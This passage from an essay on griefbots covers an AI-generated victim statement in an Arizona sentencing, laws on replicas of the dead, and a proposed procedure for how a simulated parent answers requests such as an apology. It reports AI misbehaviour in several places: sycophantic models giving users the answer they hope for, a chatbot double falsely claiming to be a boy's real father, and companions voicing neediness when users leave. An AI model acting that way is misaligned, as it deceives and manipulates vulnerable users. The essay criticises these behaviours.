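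But even if Wales was exactly right about her brother, the speech of forgiveness Horcasitas heard didn't mean that Pelkey had forgiven him. Pelkey could have done that only while he was alive. Wales could have forgiven Horcasitas for her own loss, but she wasn't offering to.

The judge responded as though Pelkey had spoken. "I loved that AI," he said, and he called the forgiveness obvious and genuine. KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting* reports that he also praised the family for letting "Chris speak from his heart as you saw it", so he hadn't entirely forgotten who wrote it. He then imposed ten and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that this was the longest term available and more than the nine years prosecutors had requested, though Good Morning America puts their request at nine and a half. The video may not have made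 him more lenient, because a victim who forgives his killer is easy to love, and that could make the crime seem worse.

Horcasitas's lawyer didn't object at the hearing but filed notice of an appeal within hours. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, the video reflected what she believed he would have said, and it matched a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out in court. The last argument is strange, because it means the judge already had Pelkey's own words.

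On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The court compared the video with photographs in an earlier case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs had come close to being unfairly emotional, but they recorded something that happened, whereas the avatar's speech came from the imagination of Pelkey's sister. The judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included.

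The judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what Pelkey's family believed he would say and what he actually thought. The avatar had also called itself a true representation of him, and the judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes this as a problem of attribution. The video opened with a disclosure that it was made with software, but the sentencing judge still treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own.

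Wales thinks the criticism of the judge is unfair. She says in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but the excerpts in the court's opinion show him returning to it several times. She doesn't deny that she meant to sway him, and asks why victims' families shouldn't use every means of conveying who someone was. The same judge will sentence Horcasitas again, and Wales is prepared to read the script aloud herself. She says the delivery method will change but "Chris's sentiment" will not.

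How the words are delivered matters more than that suggests. When Wales reads them, everyone can see a sister saying what she believes about her brother, and can allow for her love and grief. This is third-person mode with a human speaker. A daughter alone with her phone faces the same problem as the judge, though the ruling places no duty on her because it concerns fairness to a defendant. She can't tell from a banner labeling the speaker as an AI which sentences came from her father.

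### What the law requires

Most of the relevant law concerns consent, disclosure or commercial use, and very little of it concerns whether a simulation is accurate.

Hoek and colleagues noted in 2024 that privacy after death in the United States was a matter for the states. Since 2025, California has held people liable for using a digital replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording without the rights holder's consent. This protects people whose identity had commercial value, such as actors, so it would rarely cover somebody's father. California also requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and New York requires a reminder at least every three hours in a long conversation. Defamation law generally doesn't help, because in most of the country nobody can sue for libelling the dead.

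The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, covers only the living. Member states can add protection for the dead, but only some let relatives decide. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, which might cover a man who builds a replica of his former girlfriend on his own computer. A company that hosts the replica for him couldn't rely on that exemption. From August 2026, the AI Act is scheduled to require providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and to require anyone who uses a deepfake to label it. Deepfakes can include a cloned voice but not a text message in the father's spelling.

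China goes furthest in protecting the dead. Under its Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue someone who damages that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Its 2023 rules on synthetic media require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice they are editing. Rules from September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content.

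Rights of this kind are hard to apply in the father's case, because the relative who can object on his behalf may be the daughter, who is asking for the apology. Her brother could also object, if he knew about it.

None of these laws requires a griefbot to answer as the dead person would have. The GDPR comes closest for the living, since it requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections. A former girlfriend could try to argue that a company's replica holds false information about her, though it is unclear how a court would treat an invented line of dialogue.

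German law comes closest to covering simulations of the dead. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on *Mephisto*, Klaus Mann's novel about an actor who prospers under the Nazis, because the book distorted the memory of the real actor Gustaf Gründgens. German courts protect the dead against gross distortions of their lives, though the protection weakens as memory of the person fades. A published simulation that confessed to invented crimes might violate that protection. A simulated father's tender apology on one woman's phone almost certainly wouldn't, so the people who build him are legally free to decide whether he apologizes.

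## Deciding which requests to grant, qualify or refuse

The law doesn't specify how the simulated father should answer, so his designers have to decide. They need a way to tell which requests to grant, because a simulation that always comforts the user will tell a widower to skip dinner with his friends. Always being faithful to the person simulated also fails as a rule, since a simulation of someone who distrusted doctors will tell a woman with a lump to keep away from them. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence about sycophancy, therapy and memory, and nobody has tried it on users.

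The software can answer small talk without screening it. When a user asks for something that matters, the software (or whoever writes its rules) works through five questions in order.

1. Is the user in danger, or losing hold of what is real?
2. Will she use the answer as information about the real person?
3. Does the answer affect someone else?
4. What does the record support?
5. Has she knowingly asked for an imagined scene?

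The answers lead to one of five responses.

- **Play the imagined scene.** The software writes words in the person's voice that the record doesn't support, because the user asked for them as fiction. It marks where the scene starts and stops, invents no past events, and keeps the scene out of the persona file.
- **Answer as the person probably would have.** The software stays in first-person mode and keeps to what the record contains or makes likely.
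- **Speak about the person.** The software switches to third-person mode and tells the user what the record contains and where it stops.
- **Leave the role.** The persona stops, and the software talks as itself about how the user is.
- **Decline.** The software won't produce what she asked for in any voice, and offers something else.

Declining a request shouldn't end the conversation. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them never to quit a conversation about mental health. It gave "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as an example of a bad reply.

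### How to answer the questions

The software should check for danger first, because if the user is in danger, nothing else could justify carrying on in her father's voice. A threat of suicide is the clearest sign, but the software should also react if she has stopped sleeping or treats his replies as orders. Most alarms will be false. If one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger, and a monitoring model catches 90% of those but also reacts to 5% of the others, then in 10,000 conversations it will catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and interrupt about 500 harmless ones. The software should therefore respond to an alarm by asking her a plain question as itself, rather than by locking her account.

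Her wording gives some clue to whether she wants information. "Did you ever regret it?" suggests she wants a fact, while "pretend" or "I want to practise" suggests she wants a scene. Her plans are a better clue. If she means to tell her aunt what he says, for instance, she probably wants information. When she does, the software has to keep to what the record supports and not play an imagined scene.

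A user can accept risks only for herself. If an answer could harm someone else's finances, reputation or safety, such as her brother's, the software shouldn't give it in the represented person's voice, even if the user would be happy with a fiction.

The software should show a daughter the record of what her father said before it writes an imagined scene, because she can't knowingly ask for something he didn't say until she knows what he did say. She also has to understand that software is writing the words and that his messages don't support them. A banner at the top of the screen can't show that she understands this, but her own words can, such as "He'd never have said it, but write it for me." If she types only "Say you're sorry," the software has to ask why she wants the apology.

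It also has to ask the daughter again when her purpose may have changed. She could request an exercise and, a few days later, quote it to her aunt as what her father thought.

### The father's apology, as an exercise and as proof

Suppose the daughter writes that she knows her father would never have apologised, but wants to hear an apology once so she can practise answering him. The simulated father can apologise even though his record points to a denial, because she has said she knows this, isn't in danger, isn't asking what he felt, and doesn't plan to show the apology to anyone.

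He shouldn't add that he nearly told her at her wedding, since she might later remember that as real. He also shouldn't have the last word, because clients in therapy seemed to gain most from what they said themselves. The scene should leave her time to reply, and the software should then step out of the role and ask her how it was. A more cautious designer would have her write his lines, with the software only prompting her.

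This permission is the most doubtful, because nobody has assessed her for severe traumatic stress. A company that can't screen its users shouldn't offer the scene to people whose parents were violent, though it could reasonably offer it to someone whose father missed every school play.

The next evening she writes, "I need to know if he was ever sorry." Now she wants information, so the software should speak about him rather than as him. It can tell her that she raised the subject with him once in writing, that he brushed it aside, and that nothing else in his messages shows regret. It should add that people can feel regret without writing it down. An apology in his voice would be the worst reply, because she would take it as evidence that he was sorry, when the software would apologise on behalf of nearly anyone it simulated.

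She might answer, "Fine, just say it then." Taken literally, that is a request for a scene, but her purpose probably hasn't changed in twenty seconds. The software could offer to play the scene a day later. The one-day delay is a guess at how long the question takes to feel less urgent, and a trial might show that an hour is enough or that the delay makes no difference.

If she wants to practise answering the remark about her imagination, no fiction is needed because the remark is in the record. The software can answer as he probably would have. Screening is at least as necessary, though, because she would be hearing the original insult again.

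### Forgiveness from a loving grandmother

The granddaughter who had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead wanted to feel forgiven. Suppose she has hundreds of her grandmother's messages, and in a dozen of them her grandmother tells her to stop blaming herself for things. The simulated grandmother can tell her to stop blaming herself for that thought too. The granddaughter would partly be using the reply as information about her grandmother, but the messages support it and it affects nobody else.

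A comforting answer is not in itself a sign of sycophancy. A designer who responded to sycophancy by making every persona a little colder would misrepresent this grandmother and needlessly hurt her granddaughter.

She needs only reassurance, so the reply should stop there. A man who secretly took money from his mother's account is asking for more than that. His mother never found out, and her messages can't show what she would have said if she had. The software can speak about her and tell him how she reacted when his brother lied to her about money. If the theft also reduced his sister's inheritance, his sister is the person he should talk to.

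### Practising for a talk with a living parent

A man plans to tell his mother tomorrow that she has to stop driving. She is stubborn, so he asks the software to play her while he practises. He will use its replies to predict hers, so the software should answer as she probably would.

If the simulated mother gives way after his second sentence, he learns that two sentences are enough. The next day his real mother picks up the car keys, and he has nothing left to say. The simulated customers who asked about prices instead of walking away suggest that giving way too easily is also the mistake a model is most likely to make. Suppose the real mother would give way one time in five, but the persona gives way four times in five. If he practises five times, he has about a one in three chance of never meeting a refusal (0.8^5 = 33%). With an accurate persona, the chance is about one in 3,000.

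The designer can decide in advance that the simulated mother will refuse to stop driving in four runs and agree in one. The refusals should differ, since a real mother might shout, change the subject or cry. The simulation also shouldn't be harsher than the user's real mother, because he might then put off talking to her for another month while she keeps driving. Afterwards, the software should remind him that all five runs were guesses and ask when he is going to see her.

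His mother hasn't agreed to any of this. A rehearsal can work from a few lines of description, which the software deletes afterwards, so it intrudes on her much less than a permanent replica would. Manevich and Haber rate the risk that a simulation will displace the relationship as high when the represented person is still alive. Their proposed ethical framework lists "living presence" alongside consent, intended benefit, vigilance against harm, and accountability. A rehearsal does fairly well by that standard because it prepares him for the real conversation.

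If the parent is violent, the software should leave the role and talk with the son about whether he should visit at all, and who could go with him. A son who has practised on a mild version of a dangerous father may be less careful when he meets the real one.

### A former partner who may not care any more

A man builds a replica of his former girlfriend from three years of chat logs and asks it if she still cares about him. He wants a fact about a living person, and the replica will almost certainly err toward the answer he hopes for. She wrote nearly all of those messages while they were together, so they would support a yes whatever she feels now. Adding more of them would only make the replica's answer more confident.

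The software should speak about her, and tell him that the messages stop in March and can't show what she has felt since. She could tell him herself, and by leaving she may already have told him. If she has asked him not to contact her, the software should decline to play her at all, even in a scene he knows is imaginary, because she is alive and has refused this kind of contact. It could instead help him write a letter he won't send.

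His question becomes dangerous if he means to act on the answer. Someone who reads "I miss you too" in her style may go and wait outside her flat. The software should then stop imitating her and talk to him about his plan, because she is the person at risk.

### An inheritance and a decision about life support

Two siblings have inherited their mother's house in equal shares. The brother wants to sell it. His sister has simulated their mother from her own messages, and she asks, "Mum, who did you really want to have it?"

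The software should decline to give a verdict, because her brother would lose by the answer and isn't in the conversation. He could also build a simulation from his own messages, and it might well favour him, because most people write about a house differently to a child who loves it than to one who worries about the roof. Neither replica would be better evidence than the other, and nobody should give weight to a new sentence in their mother's voice. If a real message bears on the question, the software can quote it with its date, and the sister can show it to her brother and their solicitor, to whom it might matter.

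Life support is a harder case because the family legitimately needs the information the software might provide. Suppose a woman lies unconscious in intensive care, and the doctors ask her son, who has her messages on his phone, what she would have wanted. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled studies comparing relatives' guesses with patients' own choices, and found that the relatives were right 68% of the time. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue for training a model on a patient's own writing to predict those choices more accurately than relatives do. If such a model worked, refusing to consult it would mean ignoring the woman's wishes out of squeamishness.

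This is a good argument for searching her messages, but not for letting the simulation speak for her. The software can find the text she sent after visiting her own father in hospital, in which she asked her children never to let that happen to her. It can also find the cheerful one about wanting to live to a hundred. The son can give both to the doctors and to whoever has the legal authority to decide, along with any living will. But if he asks the simulated mother, "Do you want us to let you go?" he may be exhausted and hoping for permission, and a sycophantic model would give it. His sister would also find it almost impossible to argue with "It's all right, love, let me go." The software should talk about the mother but decline to voice a choice for her.

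### A user who asks whether to join the dead

Late one night, the daughter types, "Should I come and be with you, Dad?" The software should leave the role at once, stay out of it for the rest of the night, and ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is, it should give her a crisis line in her country, encourage her to contact someone who can be with her, and keep talking to her.

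Having him beg her to live would be a more tempting reply, but a risky one. She might listen to him when she wouldn't listen to software, and this might work in some cases. But it would confirm that he is somewhere, watching and wanting things from her, and that belief makes joining him seem possible. It would also make her safety depend on the persona, which could stop following its instructions and miss her next message or answer it tenderly.

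Her question also touches on spirituality, a subject on which models have been especially agreeable. According to a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality, an even higher rate than for relationships. A religious user who says she'll see her father again one day may be in no danger. If the software asks her plainly whether she is and she says no, the only harm is one interrupted conversation.

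### What developers have published

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to organise the guidance around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected. These values favour telling the daughter how little the record contains, and considering the brother who isn't in the conversation.

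*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), contains the most relevant passage. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond if she saw consequences she had overlooked or had time to think. It should help her reflect but leave the decision to her. A simulated father who apologises on demand makes the first mistake, and software that quietly withholds the apology for her own good makes the second. Asking what she wants the apology for avoids both, so the passage supports asking whether she has knowingly chosen a scene. It leaves open what the father should say if she wants the apology as proof.

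OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but companies that build on its models can change a developer-level one. In the 2025 version, the ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania was at root level, and it covered indirect remarks such as "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good." The ban therefore applies to the user who wants to join her father, and a griefbot company can't override it. The rule about giving legal and medical information without definitive advice was only at developer level, so the siblings and the family at the hospital had weaker protection. Mowshowitz found the ranking essentially unchanged in October 2026.

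Under the 2025 version, models also should not be gratuitously abusive, but users could explicitly request harshness if no other rule forbade it, so a son could ask for a simulated mother who shouts.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a root-level section, added in October 2025, that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This counts strongly against having a simulated wife tell her widower to stay home. Since December 2025, OpenAI has also wanted its models to refuse violent immersive role-play with teenagers. It is unclear whether that covers a 16-year-old who wants to confront a simulation of the father who hit him.

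Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. The father's apology is a good example of the hard cases he thinks are missing. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so a designer still has to test the persona. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

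Anthropic's equivalent is a long description of the character and values it wants its model to have, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain in *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training. The constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, but playing a character doesn't break that standard. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, notes that Anthropic calls this a "performative assertion". His *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. So Claude may speak the father's lines, but it must give the daughter a straight answer if she sincerely asks what she is talking to.

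Those rules don't settle how the AI should respond when she asks if her father was sorry. She already knows she is talking to an AI, and her question is about him. An answer in his voice is only a performance if both sides treat it as one, and she would take it as a true account of what he felt. Anthropic's reasons for caring about honesty seem to favour speaking about him rather than as him, though a developer could also read the exception for characters as covering anything the simulated father says.

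Companies that sell simulated people have mostly made rules about the product as a whole. Undark's *Do ‘Griefbots’ Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* contrasts Seance AI, which intends its griefbot for short-term use and a sense of closure, with YOV, which promises that customers never have to say goodbye. Those aims would lead to very different limits on how long someone can use the simulation, but a designer couldn't use either one to decide what the father should answer on the first evening.

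Character.AI, whose users create characters for themselves and others to talk to, has told users, in a notice in its chats, to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on it as fact or advice. In 2024 it also removed a character that someone had made using the name and photograph of Jennifer Crecente, a teenager whose former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Her father learned of it from a Google alert. The company said the character broke its rules against impersonation. Applied strictly, a ban on impersonation would rule out the simulated father. With only the notice, he could say almost anything, and the daughter would have to remember that it was fiction when she least wanted to.

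### "Adults may choose their own fictions"

Someone could accept all the evidence about memory and grief and still find these questions insulting. The daughter is in her forties and knows her father is dead. She could write the apology herself, hire an actor to read it or cry over a novel in which a father like hers repents, and nobody would first ask her why. If she finds comfort in an imaginary apology, that is her business, and a company that interrogates her about it treats her as if grief had made her unable to decide for herself.

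Some evidence supports trusting the daughter. Undark describes interviews with ten mourners who used chatbots, five of whom talked to a simulation of the person they had lost. They knew what they were talking to and suspended their disbelief, and most of them stopped within a year without anyone making them. Ten volunteers can't show how other people would behave, but these ten don't seem to have needed protection. Strict products may also drive users elsewhere. The daughter can paste the description of her father into an ordinary chatbot in two minutes and get her apology without being asked any questions.

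The procedure already allows most of this, because the model plays the scene for her once she has chosen it. The model intervenes only when she wants a fact or when the fiction would harm someone else. An actor who read her the apology wouldn't claim to know her father's thoughts, and if she asked, he would tell her he didn't know them.

The case still in dispute is the one where she has heard that the record contains no regret, insists on the apology anyway, and will probably half believe it. The objection seems right here. If she is safe, the scene stays private and the software has told her plainly what it has no evidence for, she is entitled to fool herself a little. Making her wait until the next day is about as much interference as the evidence can justify, and someone who puts more weight on autonomy would drop even the wait.

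### "No machine should ever voice an apology for a real person"

The opposite objection is that the software should never apologise for the man it simulates, whatever the user says she wants. Only he could have apologised, and a convincing imitation diminishes the apology she has been waiting for. A ban is also easy to state and test, while the procedure depends on a model judging her purpose from a few typed lines, and she can get round it by typing "this is an exercise". Once she has the apology, she can forward it to her aunt without the conversation that came before it.

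The philosophical objection that a simulated apology isn't a real one would also apply to the Dutch deepfake sessions, in which a psychologist apologised in the voice of an abuser who had never done so. Having a human speak the words didn't make the apology real. If those sessions were acceptable, a machine's apology can't be wrong just because it isn't real. The psychologist was responsible for the patient and could see her face, which is a good reason to involve a clinician but not a reason to refuse every scripted apology.

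The practical half is much stronger, and an example with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose 1,000 people ask their simulations for an apology. Of these, 300 want it as an exercise, and the other 700 want to know whether the real person was sorry. The software judges their purpose correctly 90% of the time. It will perform the apology for 270 people who wanted an exercise and, by mistake, for 70 who will take it as evidence, whereas a ban would deny it to everyone.

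The procedure helps 270 people and harms 70, so it does better than the ban as long as one mistaken apology does less than about 3.9 times as much harm as one exercise does good (270 ÷ 70). If the software were right 99% of the time, it would help 297 people and mislead seven, and the limit would rise to about 42 times. At 80%, it would help 240 and mislead 140, and the limit would fall to about 1.7 times.

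Nobody knows how large the harm or the benefit is. But a company can measure how often its software misjudges requests by having people send it requests whose purpose is known and counting the mistakes. Until it does, it should adopt the ban for serious wrongs and offer to help the daughter write the apology herself.

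## How to word the disappointing answer

If a designer decides that the simulated father won't apologise, the software still has to give his daughter some reply. One safeguard is for the software to talk about him instead of as him. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tried both modes with bereaved people, and the third-person version created less distance than they had expected.

### Sixteen mourners and two modes

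Manning and colleagues recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50, ten of whom had lost a grandparent. Each described the dead person's character and way of talking. They then chatted by text with two versions, one that spoke as the person and one that spoke about them, for about 20 minutes each and in random order. One researcher stayed on the video call. Another, with the camera off, passed each message to GPT-4, checked the reply, edited it lightly and sent it on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The participants knew this operator was there.

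First-person mode generally felt closer. One woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad", and another thanked her grandmother for keeping a promise to visit her after death. A few people preferred third-person mode. One found first-person mode "almost too real", and another said a narrator who delivered monologues was a better likeness because her grandmother had always talked at her.

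Tone mattered more than facts to people who chatted with simulations of dead loved ones. The simulations sometimes made up facts, which didn't seem to spoil the experience, but participants disliked endearments such as "champ" that the dead person would never have used, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026). One man's simulated stepfather had the right background but greeted him in the wrong way. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he said. A woman whose simulated grandmother used the wrong Spanish endearments kept going anyway.

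Participants often talked to the third-person version as if it were the person. Some called it "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it said it would be speaking about their grandparent. One man wrote, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path," and asked what his grandfather would say. The software described what he would have said, and the man replied that it sounded like him. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

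One participant said "you" to the chatbot but said he didn't see it as a person, so the word alone doesn't prove that a user is confused. Still, the man who asked for advice accepted a new opinion that the software attributed to his grandfather, even though it referred to the grandfather as "he" throughout. Changing the pronoun or adding a single label at the start won't by itself keep users aware that the person is simulated or stop the software from making things up.

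Tone was a large part of what made the simulations convincing, so software that writes about the father should also drop his spelling, his jokes and his pet names for her. Otherwise the message will still sound as if he wrote it.

The study has clear limits. The participants had all agreed to try the technology, and they used it once, with one researcher watching and another checking every reply. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current product would answer within seconds, which might make either mode more absorbing. Manning and colleagues don't count how many people spoke directly to the third-person version. They also contradict themselves about whether the woman who felt closure had lost a grandmother, a mother or a sister. They didn't follow up with anyone, so we don't know how long her closure lasted.

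### Three ways to refuse

Suppose the daughter types, "Dad, I need you to say you're sorry for hitting me." The software could refuse in character:

> I'm not getting into all that. You coming Sunday?

This follows the one exchange on record, but it leaves out his remark about her imagination and doesn't deny that he hit her. It could still hurt nearly as much as the original, and she may take it as further proof that he was never sorry. It suits almost only someone who has asked to practise answering him.

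The software could also speak about him:

> He doesn't apologise for it in any of the messages or voicemails you gave me. You raised it with him once, and he brushed it off. I can show you that message if you'd like. I can't tell from any of this whether he was ever sorry.

This is the most accurate of the three replies, but it can sound formal and impersonal. She may also answer "Dad, please" as though he had written it. If she does, the software should briefly repeat that it is talking about him. It shouldn't invent a narrator to make the distinction clearer. One man in the Colorado study was uncomfortable when the third-person version introduced itself as his grandfather's representative, because it felt like "someone I barely even know".

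If she is very upset, the software should leave the role:

> I've stopped writing as your dad. You've asked him for something that matters a lot, and this seems to be hurting you. We can keep talking for as long as you want. Is anyone with you tonight?

She may feel rejected a second time, because the father she was talking to vanished just when she asked him to own up. The software may also have misjudged her. If she is crying with relief, she won't want an interruption, so it should be easy for her to say she's fine and go back to the conversation.

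Mixing the voices is worse. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models keep to written role instructions. Under its rules for playing an undead king, "as the AI antagonist, my answer is..." counts as a partial failure to stay in character. If the simulated father wrote, "As an AI, love, I can't say that," his daughter couldn't tell whether the character or the software was refusing her. The software should change voice in a separate message that looks different on the screen.

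Refusals also often begin with "I'm sorry, but". In this conversation, she has been waiting for those words, and she could mistake them, in his voice, for the start of an apology. The designer should remove them from every refusal the father gives.

### Admitting that the record is silent

She learns from the third-person reply what the software searched, what it found and what it can't determine. "I don't have enough information" would also be true, but it would leave her wondering whether a better search would find an apology.

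After admitting that it doesn't know, a model is likely to add something kind, such as "He may have carried it with him all his life." This is hard to fault because it says "may have", but the user will probably remember the regret and forget the "may". If the model mentions possible regret at all, it should explain that some people regret things they never write down, while others feel no regret.

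Small physical details are a subtler problem. A participant in the Colorado study was struck when the third-person version said her grandmother might have spoken about someone with "a slight shake of the head" and "a softness in her voice". GPT-4 had only a short description, so it very likely made up the gesture. If the software wrote that the father "might have looked away for a moment", his daughter would picture him ashamed and could later mistake the image for a memory. A reply about him shouldn't include gestures, feelings or motives that the record doesn't support.

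### Refusing without inventing cruelty

A designer worried about undeserved comfort can overcorrect. Some violent fathers might say "You were a difficult child and you had it coming," but nothing in this father's messages resembles that. She would hear an insult he never gave her, and it might stay with her longer than a false apology.

A refusal in his voice can hold back what she wants, but it shouldn't add an accusation, an insult or a new account of the beatings. When two refusals fit the record equally well, the software should choose the one that asserts less, such as "I'm not getting into all that" rather than "I never touched you."

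A refusal can even be affectionate. Jason Gowin is the living father whose chatbot double invented a memory of a road trip. His ten-year-old son, Jayce, chats a few times a week with the double, which the family calls Robo-Dad. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that when they first got it, Jayce asked if it was his real dad and it said yes, so the family had to tell it that it couldn't claim that. More recently, when Jayce told it he wanted to cheat on an assignment, it answered, "I know you're a smart cookie and that you don't need to cheat."

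The first answer was probably more welcome, but it was false, and a young child could easily have believed it. The second refuses to endorse the cheating in one friendly sentence, without a lecture on academic honesty. It's a good model for similar everyday requests. But Jayce's real father is in the house and can correct Robo-Dad, and he presumably doesn't want his son to cheat either.

The same technique would go badly wrong with the other father. "You're a tough girl, you don't need me to say it" is also friendly, but the compliment lets him avoid admitting what he did. The line is also invented unless his messages show him talking like that. The daughter might find it harder to answer than a plain refusal, since she would have to argue with a compliment.

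### How people react to refusals

No published experiment seems to have tested how users react when a griefbot refuses them, so the evidence comes from studies of other chatbots. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of reply to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for classic jokes, by having 480 people rate 3,840 replies. The table shows how each kind would apply to the father.

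| Kind of reply | In the father's case | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't say that." | Worst |
| Redirection | "I can't say that, but I can show you what he wrote about your childhood." | In between |
| Explained refusal | "I can't say that, because nothing he wrote supports it." | In between, slightly better than redirection |
| Partial compliance | "Things weren't always easy back then, love." | Best of the refusals |
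| Full compliance | "I'm sorry I hit you." | Best |

In partial compliance, the chatbot gives a vague reply that seems cooperative and never says that it is refusing. This lowered people's opinion of the chatbot less than half as much as a direct refusal did. For the daughter, it would be the most misleading of the four refusals, because she could easily take a vague line about hard times for the start of a confession. The participants also preferred full compliance even when the user's motive was harmful, so their ratings are a poor guide to what a chatbot should say.

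The ratings are more useful for choosing between the honest refusals. Refusals were easier to take when they included an explanation or an alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, in which people also found brief denials more frustrating than informative or redirecting ones. The designer can give a reason and then offer something else. But Zheng and colleagues tested single replies written in advance, and no one in their study was making a request to a simulation of a dead parent.

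One sentence is usually enough to explain a disappointing answer. The explanation becomes a lecture when it is about the user instead of the record. The software can check whether "Nothing he wrote supports it" is true, but "Seeking validation from a simulation may not be healthy for you" is a judgement about the user based on twenty minutes of conversation, and she would be right to resent it.

Zheng and colleagues found that whether a reply matched people's expectations explained more of their reaction than anything else they examined. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people who used chatbots for mental health support or worked in mental health, and interviewed 16 of them. They similarly argue that a user's experience of a refusal starts with what the user believes the chatbot will do, and they recommend telling people the chatbot's limits early.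 Before the daughter's first conversation, the software could display, "This will answer from what you give it. If he never gave you something in life, you may not get it here either."

People in the survey rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the effect within the first few hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer. This suggests that a refusal can hurt at first and seem reasonable later. If so, a thumbs-down from the daughter that evening would make the reply look worse than it was. But the evidence is thin, because the difference is small, most people were judging somebody else's refusal, and only 13 of the 32 users had received one themselves while seeking support.

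### Leaving the role without leaving the user

When safety rules stop an emotional conversation, chatbots often switch to a script such as "I can't continue this conversation." In *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), users describe this as awkward, arbitrary or an outright rejection. These accounts don't show how common the reaction is, but the daughter could easily share it. If her father used to walk out whenever she raised the subject, a simulation of him that ends the session does the same thing. The software should stop playing the father and keep talking with her.

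She also needs a way to stop the father herself. Players of live role-playing games use the word "bleed" for a character's feelings spilling over into the player's own life, and their games have safety rules to protect against it. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!"* (2026) applies the idea to a conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and a chatbot that asked him whether he liked and trusted it. When Roose asked it to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake, it did so at once, but the conversation still left him deeply unsettled. Because the effects of a scene can outlast it, the software has reason to ask her how she is once the father has gone.

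The rules in *RoleFUZZER* give the player a safeword, "lantern", but also require the model to respond to a plain request to stop or a sign of real distress. Mocking the player for stopping is a clear breach. The father might well have said "Giving up already?" when his daughter backed out of an argument. Even if that line is in his messages, the simulation shouldn't use it when she wants to stop.

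It also shouldn't make her feel guilty for leaving. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally and never express neediness or distress when a user leaves. Anthony, who talks over dating advice with his simulated cousin, recently told it he was thinking of letting it go. It agreed he might have a point, but began with "As much as it pains me to admit". The phrase is mild and perhaps in character, but a designer should still cut it, because someone less ready to leave might stay to spare the cousin's feelings.

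### Why a disclaimer after every line won't help

Even if one label at the start isn't enough, adding "I am an AI" to everything the father writes may not help and could do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against constant reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. Studies show that people who form close relationships with chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human and get attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could also make a lonely person feel lonelier.

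The researchers also raise a more serious danger. If a reminder tells a user that her companion can't be reached in this reality, she may think about leaving it to join him. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join a chatbot. The thought comes even more easily to someone talking to a simulation of her dead father. The researchers base this argument on related research, not a trial of reminders, and they say reminders may be useful in some contexts. They suspect that reminders do less harm when the conversation is less intense.

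That creates a difficulty, because the daughter most needs to remember what she is talking to when the conversation is most intense. The designer can partly avoid it by labelling doubtful claims instead of repeatedly labelling the speaker. She already knows the speaker is an AI, but she might believe a doubtful claim unless the software says "That isn't in his messages" when the claim comes up. When the software quotes a real message, it can show the date, so that she can tell his words from new ones without a warning under each line. The designer can show any legally required reminder at a calm moment, as long as the timing still complies.

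### When she asks again

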